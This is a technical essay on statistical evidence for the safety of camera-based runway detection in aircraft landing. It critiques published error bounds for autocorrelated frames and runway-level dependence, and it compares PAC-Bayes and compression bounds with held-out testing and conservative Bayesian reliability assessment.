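Daedalean's system takes six images per second with a 12-megapixel camera. One neural network finds the runway, and the system cuts out that part of the image and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. The runway extractor, an ensemble of four networks with different starting parameters, then estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image, along with the uncertainty of each. Ordinary software converts the six numbers and the runway width into the aircraft's position and attitude, and a Kalman filter smooths the result. The published bound applies only to the runway extractor.

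The developers used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. About 85 percent went into training. Six validation sets held roughly 2,000 images each, or about four approaches' worth. The developers did not prepare a test set because the system was still in its design phase and a suitable set would have cost too much. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and use validation data instead.

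For the coverage analysis, they divided the aircraft's position into 1,000 cells, and the training and validation images together filled about 700. Most of the empty cells represent situations that would be dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway. They also found too few images of bad weather, and none of runways wider than 50 metres or of desert. They concluded that the data were not complete enough. The figure of 700 is also a generous measure of test coverage, because it includes the training images and does not reflect how many runways contributed to each cell.

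The flight tests in Florida add a little evidence. The system flew 18 approaches, all on 31 March 2021, with the same aircraft and camera. It worked well on most of them, but on two of the four approaches to one unseen runway, it also detected a parallel runway and then gave no guidance. Even 18 successes in 18 independent approaches would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

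### Normalized errors

The bound applies to normalized errors. In simplified form, each is the network's error divided by the standard deviation that the network predicted for that image:

$$e=\frac{\text{estimate}-\text{true value}}{\text{predicted standard deviation}}.$$

If the network is 5 pixels off and predicted a standard deviation of 10, the normalized error is 0.5. If the predictions are unbiased and the uncertainties are right, normalized errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normalization makes it possible to pool images taken near the runway with images taken far away, where larger errors are typical.

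The Kalman filter needs this information because it weights each measurement by its stated uncertainty. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that a filter gives unreliable measurements too much weight if their stated uncertainties are too small. A limit on normalized errors still allows large errors in pixels or metres, because a network that predicted huge uncertainties would have small normalized errors and be of no use for landing. The developers therefore have to limit the predicted uncertainties as well.

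On the validation data, the standard deviations of the normalized errors were between 0.51 and 0.73, so the network generally overestimated its uncertainty. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but this result is an average over the images in that set.

### How the published bound works

Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of the six normalized errors follows a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the images are independent, the average of $n$ errors is also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With probability $1-\delta$, it therefore satisfies

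$$|\bar e-\mu|\le \frac{z_\delta\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad z_\delta=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

The true $\sigma$ is unknown, so they assume that it is below 5. They then apply similar reasoning to the squared errors, whose sum follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, and combine the two results into an interval for $\sigma$. They use a union bound with $\delta=10^{-7}/12$ so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with 99.99999 percent confidence. For this $\delta$, $z_\delta$ is about 5.76, so with $n$ equal to one million, the interval for each mean has a half-width of $5.76\times5/1000$, or about 0.029.

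Three choices in this calculation deserve scrutiny.

The million images are hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues took the means and standard deviations from the validation data and assumed, "for the sake of the example (and optimistically)", that a million test images would give the same values. The held-out approaches and runways contain at most about 8,000 images. With 8,000 images, the same formula gives a half-width of 0.32, eleven times the published figure, before correcting for dependence.

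They also left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. Including it would have shifted the simulated glide slopes. Excluding it is reasonable when demonstrating a method on well-behaved data, but the resulting bound does not cover an operation that includes such runways. If that runway made up a tenth of the operation and had an average normalized error of 2, while the others averaged 0, the overall mean would be 0.2, far outside an interval of ±0.029. A team that drops a runway after seeing the results also has to exclude it from the operational design domain, and needs a way to recognise similar runways in advance.

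The remaining problem is the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Plots show that the errors fit a normal distribution well in the middle and depart from it mainly at the extremes. This has little effect on the interval for the mean, because the average of many errors is nearly normal. It has more effect on statements about rare large errors, which depend heavily on the extremes.

### Recomputing the bound for dependent frames

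Balduzzi and colleagues measured autocorrelation times of about 3 seconds, or 18 frames, called the correlation significant, and recommended that a complete analysis account for it. The next table includes this correction for the means, with each half-width multiplied by the square root of the autocorrelation time in frames.

| Runway parameter | Measured mean | Published interval | Autocorrelation time | Effective samples in a million | Corrected interval |
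|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 3.09 s | 53,900 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 3.52 s | 47,300 | −0.04 to 0.22 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 3.36 s | 49,600 | −0.06 to 0.20 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 3.00 s | 55,600 | −0.10 to 0.15 |
| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 2.72 s | 61,300 | −0.12 to 0.12 |
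| Threshold distance | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 3 s (assumed) | 55,600 | −0.23 to 0.01 |

(All means and intervals are in predicted standard deviations. Balduzzi and colleagues give no averaged autocorrelation time for the threshold distance. On two example approaches it was 1.28 and 2.00 seconds.)

Corrected for dependence, the million images are equivalent to roughly 50,000 independent ones, and the intervals become 4.0 to 4.6 times as wide. Four of the six published intervals exclude zero, which is evidence of bias, although Balduzzi and colleagues treat zero-mean errors as established when they design the filter. After the correction, only the horizontal position of the vanishing point still shows a clear bias.

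The intervals for the standard deviations widen too, but usually by less, because squared errors tend to lose their correlation faster than the errors themselves. If the errors are normal and their correlation decays exponentially, the upper limit for the horizontal vanishing point rises from 0.74 to about 1.0. Under the normal model, errors of more than three predicted standard deviations would occur in about 0.014 percent of images at the published limits and about 0.6 percent at the corrected limits, roughly 40 times as many.

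The published intervals for the means assume that $\sigma$ is below 5. If the true standard deviation is no more than about 1.1, as the measured values suggest, this assumption makes the intervals wide enough to account for the dependence between frames. That protection is unintended, and a team that replaced 5 with a more realistic value to get a tighter bound would lose it.

A faster camera adds little independent data. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view at 6 frames per second, or 9 hours at 30, but the faster recording would be less diverse. The autocorrelation time implies about one independent sample every 3 seconds, so 46 hours provide some 54,000 independent samples and 9 hours about 11,000. Annotating either set would take 20 people roughly six weeks, so it makes sense to fly for longer and label fewer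 frames per second.

The autocorrelation times may be too short, because they come from approaches in the training set. For the inclination error, the time was 1.56 seconds on one training approach and 6.00 seconds on one validation approach. Two approaches are weak evidence, but a time of 6 seconds would make that parameter's interval six times as wide as the published one.

### Dependence between runways

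The autocorrelation calculation misses errors that stay constant throughout an approach, because it subtracts each approach's average error before measuring correlation. For example, if the network always places the vanishing point of one runway too far to the left, the measured autocorrelation time doesn't increase. The design effect can include such errors.

Suppose the average normalized error has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runways, and the errors on any one runway have a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation between two images of the same runway is then $0.04/(0.04+0.36)=0.1$. If the million images come from 14 runways, one for each airport in the project, they estimate the overall average no more precisely than 140 independent images would. The standard deviation of that average is about $0.2/\sqrt{14}=0.053$, and more images of the same runways would hardly reduce it.

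At the published confidence level, the half-width becomes 0.31 if the team knows how much runways differ. If the team has to estimate this from the 14 runway averages, it must use a t distribution, which raises the half-width to about 0.70, or 24 times the published value. Even the 0.70 figure assumes that runway averages follow a normal distribution far into the tails, which 14 runways are too few to check. Reducing the half-width to the published 0.029 would take about 1,600 runways.

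The difference between runways assumed here is an invented figure, and it may well be too small for unseen runways. If the network's predicted uncertainties were right, about 68 percent of errors would fall within one predicted standard deviation. In the measurements taken partway through training, only 23 percent of the vertical vanishing-point errors on unseen runways fell within that range. If the errors are normally distributed, a constant offset of about 1.7 predicted standard deviations would produce this result, as would a spread 3.4 times as large as the network predicted.

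Collecting data at more airports therefore tightens the bound more than collecting more data at each one. If the operator will use only a fixed list of runways, it can instead test every runway on the list and weight each runway's results by its number of landings. Differences between runways then no longer add uncertainty to the average, but flights on the same day at the same runway are still dependent.

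### The input monitor

A bound for the runway extractor applies only to images that contain a runway, but the first network sometimes passes it an image of a road or a river. A runtime monitor is meant to reject these images. It computes a score from the ensemble's predicted uncertainty, including the disagreement among its four networks, and rejects the image if the score is above a threshold.

At the chosen threshold, the monitor had a recall of 96.4 percent and a precision of 98.6 percent. A higher threshold raised recall and lowered precision, which implies that a positive here means an accepted image. If so, the monitor accepted 96.4 percent of the runway images, and 1.4 percent of the images it accepted showed no runway. The runways it wrongly rejected were hard to see, very far away or very close.

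The precision depends on how many false detections the developers included in the evaluation. If false detections were five times as common in flight and the monitor accepted the same share of them, precision would drop to about 93 percent. The developers also chose the threshold to maximize the product of precision and recall, so both figures are probably slightly too high. A rejection rate of 3.6 percent is much less troublesome when the rejections are scattered single frames than when they cover several consecutive seconds of video. The monitor was not active during the flight tests, so they provide no evidence about it.

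### Carrying the errors through the Kalman filter

A Kalman filter predicts the aircraft's next position from a model of its motion, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Balduzzi and colleagues used simulation to see how the extractor's errors affect the final position. They generated an approach, calculated the six true runway parameters at every time step, and added random errors based on the means and standard deviations in their bound. They then ran the result through the position calculation and the filter and compared the output with the true path. The simulation needs no images, so a team can simulate as many approaches as it likes.

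The demonstration covered one straight and one curved approach, with up to 20 runs of each. Without a filter, the positions were very noisy, especially on the curved approach. A moving average over 2 seconds reduced the noise but left some outliers, and the Kalman filter removed those too.

But the simulation drew a new, independent error for every frame, although the measured errors were correlated over time. Independent errors are easier to filter out than correlated ones, because positive and negative errors soon cancel. A plain average over 12 frames, or 2 seconds, reduces independent errors by 71 percent. If the correlation decays exponentially with an autocorrelation time of about 3 seconds, the same average reduces the errors by less than 20 percent. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias at all. The Kalman filter is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it also assumes independent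 errors, so its uncertainty estimate will be too small.

The calculation for the runway tracker has the same weakness. The tracker loses the runway after a set number of consecutive misses. For a miss rate of 10 percent and a 5-minute track, Balduzzi and colleagues give a probability of 0.016 of losing the runway if the limit is five misses, and $1.6\times10^{-7}$ if it is ten. A 3-second patch of glare covers 18 frames, so it alone can make the tracker lose the runway at either limit.

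Engineers can fix the simulation with little effort by generating errors with the measured correlation over time and adding a random offset for each runway. Balduzzi and colleagues mention the first change, along with filters designed for correlated errors. Later work has concentrated on individual images. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict normally distributed errors for runway points and added a check that rejects sets of points that don't fit the runway's known shape. They note that Kalman filters assume white noise, meaning errors that are uncorrelated over time. Good uncertainty estimates for single images do not remove that correlation. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) tests limits on position errors by adding independent normal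 noise to the coordinates of the four runway corners. Haze or a badly fitted camera could shift all four corners together, and the shifted corners may still fit the runway's shape well enough to pass a consistency check.

### A test set from nine flights

The certification set of Durand and colleagues contains 3,488 images from nine flights, an average of about 388 per flight. If the network found the runway in every image, the upper limit on its miss rate would depend on the correlation between misses on the same flight, which can't be estimated from a test with no errors.

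| Correlation within a flight | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,488 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 717 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 9 | 28% |

The limits between the two extremes are approximate because they put an effective sample size into the binomial formula. The last limit doesn't require an estimate of the correlation. If nine independent flights contain no misses, then with 95 percent confidence at most 28 percent of such flights contain a miss. The average miss rate per image, with every flight weighted equally, is therefore also at most 28 percent.

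Nine flights can also visit only a few of the 65 airports the airline serves, so the table leaves out most of the differences between runways. Durand and colleagues estimate their failure probability from simulated approaches, not from this test set. Confirming their requirement of at most one failure in 10,000 approaches by direct testing would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, at 95 percent confidence.

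## Bounds from training data and model complexity

Images reserved for a test can't be used for training, and Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, put the usual sacrifice at 10 to 35 percent of the data. Another family of bounds needs no test set. These bounds start from the error rate on the training images and add a penalty for the risk that the network has merely memorised them:

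$$\text{true error rate}\;\le\;\text{training error rate}+\text{penalty}.$$

The penalty depends on how complex the family of possible networks is, or on how much the chosen network learned from the data. For the deep networks used in perception, the oldest of these bounds put the limit on the error rate above 100 percent. Newer bounds give usable figures on small image benchmarks, but they are still looser than the bound from an ordinary test on held-out data, and the tightest also use held-out data.

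### Counting all possible networks

A team that picks the best of 100 networks on a test set has to divide $\delta$ by 100. Training is also a choice, made among all the networks that the parameters allow. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, state the bound that follows for $M$ possible parameter settings and $n$ independent images. With confidence $1-\delta$,

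$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ can be the training error rate, because the bound holds for all $M$ networks at once. Ten million parameters of 32 bits each allow $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so $\ln M$ is about 222 million. With 200,000 training images, roughly the number used for Daedalean's landing system, the penalty is 23.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules out no possible error rate.

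This count treats two networks as different even if they give the same answer on every image. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the different ways in which a family can label a set of inputs instead. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in a plane into any two groups, provided the points are not in a row, but it can't do this for any four points, so straight lines have $d=3$. For two-way decisions such as "runway" or "no runway", a standard form of the bound is

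$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big(d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)},\qquad d\le 2n.$$

For a linear classifier with 20 input measurements, $d$ is 21, and 200,000 images give a penalty of about 0.10 at 95 percent confidence. For common deep networks, $d$ grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. If $d$ is ten million and the number of images is unchanged, $d$ is far above $2n$, and the term $d\ln(2en/d)$ must be replaced by $2n\ln 2$. The penalty is then 3.3. Reducing the penalty below 1 would take about 440 million images, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 13 trillion.

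A family of networks that can fit any labels includes networks that memorise the training images and do no better than chance on all others. A bound that holds for every network in the family must hold for those too, so more careful algebra would not make the bound useful.

Some later bounds, called norm-based bounds, measure the size of the weights instead of their number. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed one for a standard image classifier and got an upper limit of $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent, compared with a measured error rate of 5.8 percent. Ordinary training keeps enlarging the weights, which increases the penalty. The MLEAP Consortium lists misunderstanding such bounds among the common pitfalls of development, because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalization. A developer who chose the network with the smallest penalty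 could therefore end up with the one that performs worst on new data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. In a common form, with confidence $1-\delta$ and for every distribution $\rho$ at once,

$$R(\rho)\le\hat R(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

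The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over networks that the developers fix without looking at the $n$ images in the bound. The posterior $\rho$ is the distribution they obtain after training, typically the trained parameters plus random noise. $R(\rho)$ and $\hat R(\rho)$ are the true and training error rates, averaged over networks drawn from $\rho$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ is the average of $\ln(\rho(f)/\pi(f))$ over those networks. It is zero if training changed nothing and grows as the posterior moves away from the prior.

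The number of parameters no longer appears in the bound. Suppose the prior and the posterior both add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter, and training shifts the centre of the distribution. The divergence is then the sum of the squared shifts divided by $2\sigma^2$. If training moves each of ten million parameters by $0.01\sigma$, the divergence is 500, and with 200,000 images the penalty is 0.036 at 95 percent confidence. If training moves each parameter by $\sigma$ instead, the divergence is five million and the penalty is 3.5, which is too large for the bound to be usable.

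More noise makes the shifts relatively smaller, but it also makes the network less accurate. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of an image classifier, and its accuracy fell to 67 percent. Classifiers of this type normally get about 95 percent of images right.

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) shows how loose the bounds can be when the prior is random and does not depend on the data. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, one of the bounds on the error rate was 33.5 percent. Networks drawn from the posterior misclassified 16.3 percent of the test digits, and the single network at its centre misclassified 9.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, the best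 bound was 73.8 percent, for a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters, compared with a 90 percent error rate for random guessing.

The bound applies to a system that draws a new network from $\rho$ for every image, so the same image can produce different outputs. Extending the bound to an aircraft that carries a fixed network requires an additional argument.

### Compression bounds

If a trained network can be described in a few bits, it can't have memorised much. The proof uses the union bound again, but with unequal shares. The developers choose a code in advance, under which no network's description is the beginning of another's, and give a network with a $b$-bit description the share $2^{-b}\delta$ of the failure probability. For such a code, the shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with confidence $1-\delta$ every network satisfies

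$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 200,000 images, a penalty of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence requires describing the network in about 180 bytes, whereas ten million 32-bit parameters take up 40 megabytes. Developers therefore have to remove parameters, round the rest coarsely or train only a few adjustments. The bound then applies only to the compressed network.

Sample compression describes a network by the training images needed to rebuild it. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are enough to reproduce the network exactly, the other 45,000 can serve as a test set, with a correction for having chosen those 5,000 after seeing all the data.

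### How close the bounds come to measured error

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a deep network in 2017. In the comparison by Göring and colleagues, this bound was about 17 percent on MNIST, while the measured error rate was about 2.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues (2019) obtained a compression bound of about 46 percent on MNIST, with a measured error rate of about 1 percent. By 2022, Lotfi and colleagues had reduced the compression bound on MNIST to 11.6 percent and obtained a bound of 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10. García-Pérez and colleagues overlook the CIFAR-10 result when they present their own bound as the first for that benchmark.

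The next table shows recent results on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Measured error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 5.8% | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Sample compression, images chosen during training | 5.8% | 57.1% |
| Model compression | 5.8% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 5.8% | 28.1% |
| Sample compression, images chosen at random | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Neighbour classifier | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Exact binomial bound from 10,000 labelled test images | 4.3% | 4.7% |

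(The limits for the network with 5.8 percent errors hold with 99 percent confidence and the others with 95 percent. The last row is calculated from the measured error rate.)

Bazinet and colleagues produced the results for the first network. For every bound except the weight-size one, they trained a simpler substitute, bounded its error, and added a limit on how often it disagrees with the real network on unlabelled images. Adding such a limit also transfers a bound from the developers' version of a network to the version on flight hardware. Their best result came from a substitute trained on a random subset of the images. Because they chose the subset without using the data, the remaining images served as a test set and no complexity penalty applied. Their model-compression substitute had already been trained on half of the data before the bound was applied. The compressed adjustment that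 followed took up only about 30 bytes and improved the network marginally, if at all.

PAC-Bayes bounds have become tighter in much the same way. Developers train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on it and compute the bound on the rest. This is valid, but as García-Pérez and colleagues point out, on a task like CIFAR-10 it amounts to a more complicated train-test split. Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked 14 published results of this kind and found that in 13, a plain test bound on the network at the centre of the prior was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the test bound was 15.6 percent and the PAC-Bayes bound was 16.7 percent. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking*, a text from November 2026, still describes the best bounds for neural networks as much weaker than estimates from a train-test split.

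The theorem behind one claim of a much larger advance can't be correct as stated. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports upper limits of 30 to 56 percent on the error rates of 30 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the simplest version of the method, the limit for any network is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points. The theorem doesn't exclude a network that has memorised every training image and guesses on all others. Such a network would get a limit of 36.65 percent, although its true error rate would be about 99.9 percent.

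### Do complexity bounds explain generalization?

A test can show that a network works on new images, but not why it works. Supporters of complexity bounds hope to explain why, which would matter to a certification authority that wants more than a good test score.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes does this. They prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best obtainable limit depends only on how training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior. With one common form of the bound, certifying an error rate of 1.5 percent with 60,000 images and 96.5 percent confidence requires a prior that gives a probability of at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ to networks with a training error below 1.65 percent. Even a prior that sorted the ten digits into 20 pure groups, and only guessed the label of each group, would fall short, at $1.9\times10^{-20}$. A good bound therefore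 requires a prior that already favours good networks, and the bound doesn't explain where that prior came from.

The explanation fails outright for a classification problem that Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. The generalization gap is at most 1 percent, but they proved that a PAC-Bayes-based bound on it can't fall below 96.5 percent.

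The neighbour-classifier bound in the table is more informative. Just before its final layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, called its representation. Göring and colleagues label a new image by a vote among the training images with the closest representations. They train five extra networks, each without one fifth of the data, and add together limits on how often the vote is wrong on the missing fifth, how often the vote disagrees with the extra network, and how often the extra network disagrees with the final one on new, unlabelled images.

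Another experiment tested whether the clustering of representations matters. Networks were trained to read house numbers with a penalty for representing images of the same digit similarly. They still classified nearly 100 percent of the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images fell towards the 10 percent expected from guessing. The penalty may have damaged more than the clustering, but this is still better evidence about causes than a correlation between a bound and the test error.

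### What a certification applicant gains

A test-set bound gives the applicant a figure to compare with the permitted error rate. Complexity bounds rarely get low enough. If a network makes no errors on its training images, a sharper PAC-Bayes formula gives

$$R(\rho)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Showing an error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ at 95 percent confidence with 200,000 images requires a divergence of at most about 10. In the simplest case, this means that about one in 27,000 networks drawn from the prior would have been good enough. Developers can hardly achieve this without first training the prior on other flight images. An ordinary test needs no prior and can show the same result with about 30,000 independent images if the network makes no errors on them.

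Complexity bounds also assume that the training images are independent draws from the input distribution. Developers of perception systems deliberately add rare conditions, synthetic scenes and altered copies to their training sets, and take many frames from each approach. These practices may improve the network, but they violate the assumption. A test-set bound requires only the test set to be representative, so developers can train on any data.

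The MLEAP Consortium tried several generalization bounds on small models and then on its aviation applications. Some bounds gave precise limits on the generalization gap for moderately sized networks, but the results were inconclusive for deep networks, which include most camera-based systems. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so findings from one method did not carry over to others. The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

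Complexity bounds may be more useful during development. If the vote among neighbours is often wrong, the network has not learned to group similar scenes, and it may need more varied data or a different design. If networks trained on slightly different data often disagree, the result depends too much on which flights were in the training set.

An applicant with few labelled images but plenty of unlabelled video can also use only the last step of this method, without the neighbours. The applicant trains one network on 80 percent of the labelled flights and computes a test-set bound on its error rate from the other 20 percent. The applicant then trains the final network on all the flights and uses new, unlabelled images from the operation to compute an upper bound on how often the two networks disagree. The sum of the two bounds is a bound on the final network's error rate, even though that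 network has trained on every labelled image. This bound is never looser than the one that uses the neighbours, provided both use the same images and confidence levels, because the first network's errors can't outnumber the vote's errors plus the disagreements between that network and the vote.

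## Very small failure probabilities: testing and simulation

Held-out tests give tighter bounds than training data, but the number of trials they need grows as the permitted failure probability shrinks. By the zero-error formula, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion. Engineers have tried to reduce the number of real trials by using prior evidence, adding backup systems or testing in simulation. Each method replaces trials with an assumption, which is sometimes as hard to check as the original claim.

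### The cost in flights and hours

Xwing, the company behind the runway detector of Durand and colleagues, ran a cargo airline with about 400 flights a week. The table shows how long that airline would take to complete the trials if each approach counted as one trial. The last column counts flight hours instead, for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit to show | Trials without a failure | 400 approaches a week | 1,000 aircraft, counting hours |
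|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1.4 years | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,440 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 144,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure would lengthen each of these tests by more than half. The design also could not change during the test, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would be in service before anyone knew whether the system was safe enough.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 would take about 114 years.

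Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is therefore only one half, and showing an even chance of surviving a billion hours takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. They did not think the requirement itself unreasonable. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

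Developers also repair the failures they find, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement using data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each further improvement takes longer because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Extrapolation is even riskier for a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of failure changes parameters that it also uses for other images.

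Faster testing helps only if the system handles few inputs. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time before the first failure as $RN/P$, where $R$ is the time needed to test one input, $N$ is the number of inputs per flight and $P$ is the failure probability per flight. A controller that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 in ten hours.

Modern computers have weakened this part of the argument. Three billion simulated approaches with 540 images each, at a tenth of a second per image, would take about 5,100 years on one computer but only six months on 10,000. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulated testing on a very large scale had become feasible. They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They argued that, with so many trials, the main doubt is whether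 the test equipment is right and judges the outputs correctly. For a camera-based system, another doubt is whether the simulated images resemble real ones.

### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from design reviews, earlier products or simulation can reduce the number of trials that a Bayesian calculation requires. The usual method needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates. Nobody has the evidence to justify a prior that detailed, and the result depends heavily on those details when a test finds no failures.

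Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version to self-driving cars in which the assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, stricter than the required limit $p$. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that the requirement holds.

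If the test finds no failures, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$. Among the systems that meet the goal, one at $\varepsilon$ is the least likely to get through the test. Among those that violate the requirement, one just above $p$ is the most likely to get through. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$ is therefore at least

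$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting $C$ to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

Suppose a runway detector is allowed to fail in at most one approach in 10,000, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that it fails in at most one in 100,000. Then $n$ is $\ln(2.11)/0.00009$, or about 8,300 approaches, compared with 30,000 in the ordinary test, which uses no prior evidence. If the assessor is only 10 percent sure, the method requires 57,000, almost twice as many as the ordinary test. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. By the ordinary calculation, it would take 275 million fatality-free miles to show that the cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. It would take 69 million with a strong prior and 476 million with a weak one.

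This reduction in testing is useful, but it doesn't make very small probabilities testable. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, a goal of 10⁻⁸ and the same 90 percent prior, the detector must be tested on 8.3 million approaches, or 400 years of Xwing's flights. Failure-free testing also can't support a limit below the goal, however long it continues, because the assessor hasn't specified how likely lower failure rates are.

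The developer also has to justify the 90 percent prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after $n$ successes in $n$ earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A 90 percent prior for a new detector would therefore require eight earlier, similar detectors that all met the goal of 10⁻⁵. Each of the eight would need about 300,000 failure-free approaches to show that it met the goal. Zhao and colleagues expect strong priors to come mainly from simple, conventional safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by established methods, and not from the learned parts.

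Under this method, a failure during the test greatly increases the number of approaches required. Suppose hardware faults mean that no detector can have a failure rate below 10⁻⁹. One failure in the test then raises the requirement from 8,300 approaches to about 123,000, while the ordinary calculation requires 47,400. With one failure, the worst prior is one under which a detector that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so even a single failure is strong evidence that the tested detector does not meet it.

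Software updates raise a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles and is then updated. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, it needs about 19 million, and if 80 percent certain, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original car's 69 million because the strong prior belief applied only to the old version. The same problem arises when a network is retrained, since assessors rarely have good evidence that retraining has made nothing worse.

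The formula assumes independent trials with a constant failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the independence assumption by including the assessor's doubts about it in the calculation. Assuming a constant rate is a more serious weakness. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, points out that a single rate hides differences between operating conditions, so that miles on a quiet motorway count as much as miles in city rain. Popov uses constructed examples to show that the supposedly conservative method can then be too optimistic. Using a separate failure rate for each condition avoids this, but each condition then needs its own evidence.

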